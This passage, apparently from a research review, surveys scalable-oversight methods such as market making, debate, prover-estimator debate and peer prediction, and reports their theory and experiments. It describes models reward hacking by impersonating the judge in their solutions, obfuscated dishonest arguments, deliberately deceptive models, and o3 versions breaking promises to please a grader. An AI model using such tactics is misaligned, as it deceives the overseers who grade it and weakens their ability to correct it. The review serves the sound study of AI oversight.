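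If an outside event settles the question, traders who are not completely certain do best by reporting their true beliefs and all their evidence. For questions without such an event, the market closes after collecting a set number of pieces of evidence and picks the winning answer at random, giving better odds to answers with more support. Traders could try to influence this draw by withholding evidence, but Hossain and colleagues prove that the gain from doing so stays below any chosen limit if the draw is random enough.

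That randomness makes the result less informative. Suppose 80% of 1,000 pieces of evidence support one answer and 40% support the other, and a single trader holds 50 pieces. If the mechanism is set so that withholding evidence can change the trader's probabilities for the two answers by at most 0.05 in total, the better-supported answer has only a 60% chance of winning. Raising that chance to 98% raises the limit to 0.5. Hossain and colleagues point out that users can ignore the draw and look at the evidence, as long as traders have an incentive to submit all of it.

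Their theorems assume that traders can withhold evidence but can't fabricate or alter it. Grace's scheme also assumes this, but Hubinger's doesn't. Someone still has to check the evidence, and Hossain and colleagues propose using a language model, with traders staking money on disputes. When the traders know much more than the checker, this brings back the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve.

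### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail if the opponent cannot find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that people debating physics questions could often build a dishonest argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, some tests can quickly show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which may be infeasible. Dividing the ranges further does not make the false claim easier to find.

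Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, because factoring is known to be much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They could not find a similar way to recognise the dishonest physics arguments. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees one debater defend the argument and the other dispute it, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, checking ten steps at random will miss it 99% of the time.

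A debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a claim that would support the desired answer, is probably true if that answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many choices, either the debater is defending a true answer or they have plenty of false claims to build on.

The complexity results for debate avoid this difficulty by assuming optimal play. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to reach only MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can use randomness. Market making has a similar weakness, because an adversary that cannot find a flaw may be unable to persuade the judge that one exists.

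#### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these claims, taking into account how they depend on each other. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge.

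In each round, the prover wins points if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous ones and the prover correctly named the direction of the error. It loses points if it named the wrong direction. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover wins, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose an argument has ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 0.9 and still hold that the conclusion is false. If the prover picks a claim at random and challenges 0.9 as too low, the human will find the claim true nine times out of ten, and the prover will gain 0.1. The other time, the human will find it false, and the prover will lose 0.9. On average, the prover gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

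The estimator acts much like a market maker, because it publishes probabilities and loses points when the prover exposes a mistake in them. Unlike Hubinger's adversary, the prover must say in advance which way the estimator is wrong, so it gains nothing on average by causing surprises it cannot predict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can get a positive average score against any estimator if the prover can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's score roughly proportional to how often its answers are correct. So if the prover commits to its strategy first, nearly all its answers are correct at equilibrium. An answer counts as correct here if it follows from the human's verdicts on the smallest claims, so the theorem doesn't guarantee true answers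 when those verdicts are wrong.

Stability means that small errors in the smaller claims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 20% of the time, even if the errors tend to occur together. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10.

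The honest prover needs stability to win, but the estimator does not need it to defeat a false argument. If the only available arguments for a true answer are unstable, the answer is rejected, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision.

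The estimator's computing power is comparable to the prover's only in a loose sense. The bound on the estimator's size grows with the inverse square of the error allowed in the prover's score, and this error must be smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed score. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of claims, that score is 1/4,096, so the bound includes a factor of more than 16 million. A practical estimator might be far smaller, but the theorem does not establish this.

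The honesty results for all of these mechanisms rely on assumptions about the judge, the participants' priors or the effort needed to rebut a false claim. Market making would need similar assumptions about its judge and the effort needed for rebuttals.

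## Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have trained a market maker and an adversary against each other, as Hubinger proposed. The available evidence comes from models prompted to play the two roles without being trained for them, and from experiments on related methods, some of which included training.

### Market making by prompting

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. It prompts one model to play both the market maker and the adversary. The market maker states a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The adversary then writes one sentence for or against the claim, with instructions to move the probability as far as possible without making up information. The market maker reads the adversary's arguments so far and answers again. The exchange ends after ten answers, or earlier if the last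 three probabilities lie within 0.2 of each other. This stopping rule is loose enough that probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would end the exchange, even though the answer has just changed from no to yes and the probability is still rising.

The experiment involves no training and no human judge. It follows a 2024 notebook, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, in which Cameron Holmes showed that openly available language models could play the two roles. Holmes also left out the training steps and did not evaluate whether the procedure works.

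Gho and colleagues used five sets of questions. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and the other three (Scruples and two parts of a collection called ETHICS) contain moral questions. The researchers compared the accuracy of the market maker's last answer with that of its first. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT models, 6.1 for Qwen3 models and 5.0 for Llama 3 models. Individual models differed widely, as this selection of gains and losses in percentage points illustrates:

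| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 7.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5 | −3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −1.5 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.7 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
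| Llama 3 70B | 17.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

Most of the Llama models' average gain on TruthfulQA comes from the 70B model, since the other three gained an average of only 1.0 point. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most, because small ones cannot make good use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve or are too confident in their first answer. The largest Qwen model's gain on Scruples does not fit this pattern well. For scalable oversight, the weak results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B matter more than the large gains for Qwen3 8B, because the method is meant for models that are stronger than their supervisors.

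The market maker in this experiment revises its own answer, whereas Hubinger's predicts what a judge will finally believe. The experiment therefore tests whether criticism improves a model's answers, but not whether predicting a judge's beliefs leads to the truth. Even the benefit of criticism is uncertain, because the baseline is the model's first attempt, and a model that reconsidered its answer several times without an adversary might improve just as much. Gho and colleagues also assume that both roles act in good faith, and acknowledge that an adversary with an incentive to move the probability might use deceptive arguments.

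The paper also reports that market making was up to 8 percentage points more accurate than debate, but it gives no debate scores and does not describe the debate procedure. Its conclusion says that debate brought larger relative gains in some configurations. Both can be true if the starting points differed. For example, if market making raised accuracy from 70% to 75% and debate raised it from 60% to 67%, market making would finish 8 points ahead despite the smaller gain.

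### Measuring the incentive to tell the truth

Accuracy can be high under a method that gives a model no reason to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a judge who believes whatever a model says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The credulous judge would therefore be right more than 90% of the time, but would believe a lying model just as readily. They propose a different measure:

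agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

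Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, replacing the logarithms with a bounded score. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and the judge given a single argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge questions one model that argues for an assigned answer, scored lowest, between 0.28 and 0.37. Asking questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. Debate's lead over the judge alone is small, and the experiment used only one judge and one type of problem.

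The benchmark can accommodate any oversight method, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did not test market making. For a market maker that gives 90% to one of two answers, the benchmark's measure is the advantage of backing the true answer. With Hubinger's loss, and with the judge's final belief taken as fixed, this advantage is (2p − 1) log 9, where p is the judge's final probability for the true answer. It is 0.44 if the judge finishes at 0.6 and −0.44 if the judge finishes at 0.4. The market maker therefore has an incentive to tell the truth only if the judge finishes above 0.5.

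### A trained prover and estimator

The experiment closest to a trained market-making pair used prover-estimator debate, in which one model assigns probabilities to another's claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger models checked the smallest claims in place of a human. Over up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator learned to match the checkers' verdicts. The prover, updated every fifth round, earned rewards for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

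The training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to find an equilibrium with good incentives. Critics of market making had raised the same worry about Hubinger's adversary.

The models' limited ability may partly explain the failure. In runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only cause, but experiments with small models are weak evidence about how larger ones would train. Their setup also differs from the game in the theorem, where the estimator loses whatever the prover wins. In the experiments, the estimator instead learned to match the checkers' labels.

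### Peer prediction in practice

Training went better in the peer-prediction experiments. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore that accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the 8B model answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters supplied the peer-prediction scores. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a language-model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

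Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Language-model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads, so an honest answer improves its predictions a great deal and a deceptive one makes them worse by a larger amount than it otherwise would.

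Three of the four participants in the training setup were honest, so honest answers may have scored well partly because they resembled each other. The researchers checked this in separate scoring tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, or with participants from different model families, and weak experts still did well. The method was less reliable when half or more of four participants were deceptive. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers then scored higher than honest ones. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

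A stronger expert can also make the scores worse at identifying correct answers. In a test on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert. An ordinary 7B judge reached 0.24, the best result in that comparison. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

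### Debate with and without training

Researchers have tested debate more extensively than market making. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward if the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

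Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while rewards kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and then held up through much more training. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct reward.

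This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Market making would need comparable safeguards, since a judge's preference for long arguments would bias the market maker's predictions.

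Training also overrode the instructions in the prompts. Critics prompted to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, and models prompted to give wrong answers learned to give right ones. An adversary trained with Hubinger's reward might likewise ignore an instruction not to make up information, like the one in Gho's experiment.

When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, the results were fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies. But debate is a constant-sum game, so this is little evidence of whether Hubinger's two losses would also lead to a stable result.

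Untrained critics help only some judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The other two showed no benefit. The critic helped only where it classified answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

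Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. If the rule does hold for market making, Gho's adversary had little to contribute, because the same model played both roles. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, but in Kenton's experiment an extra round helped when the judge was especially weak. Market making relies on a long exchange, and the value of that exchange may therefore depend on how much the judge can work out alone.

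### Human judges

Most of these experiments use language models as judges, but Hubinger's proposal concerns what a person would believe. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

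The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its unusually low starting point may explain part of its gain. Its final accuracy was only modestly better than guessing. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for language-model judges were mixed. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

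When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of dissimilar judges. A market maker that predicts one judge, or a group of similar judges, could therefore learn to predict a shared error. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies such errors by adding rhetoric designed to exploit judges' biases. It keeps only debates in which the rhetoric has already shifted a language model's verdict, so it does not measure how often such rhetoric works in general.

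More research can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

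The list of suggested research questions did not help overall. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while always accepting GPT-4's answers would have given 75%. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for the wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

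In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could talk to it. People who also saw an argument for each side were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone. The researchers limit their conclusions to these simple methods and did not test debates with several turns. An adversary that searched for the strongest objection might have helped more than the participants' own research.

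### Models that side with their grader

A model that earns high rewards may have learned to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

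In the late version, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations where the grader and another authority preferred different programming styles, the models also chose the grader's preferred style more often as training went on. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

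A preference for reward is not necessarily a problem for market making, since a model with per-step myopia also has one. But the test does not distinguish between a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second would be deceptively aligned. The first could be myopic, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may stop behaving as its developers intended when no grader is present. A deployed market maker would be in that position, since no judge gives a final verdict that determines its reward.
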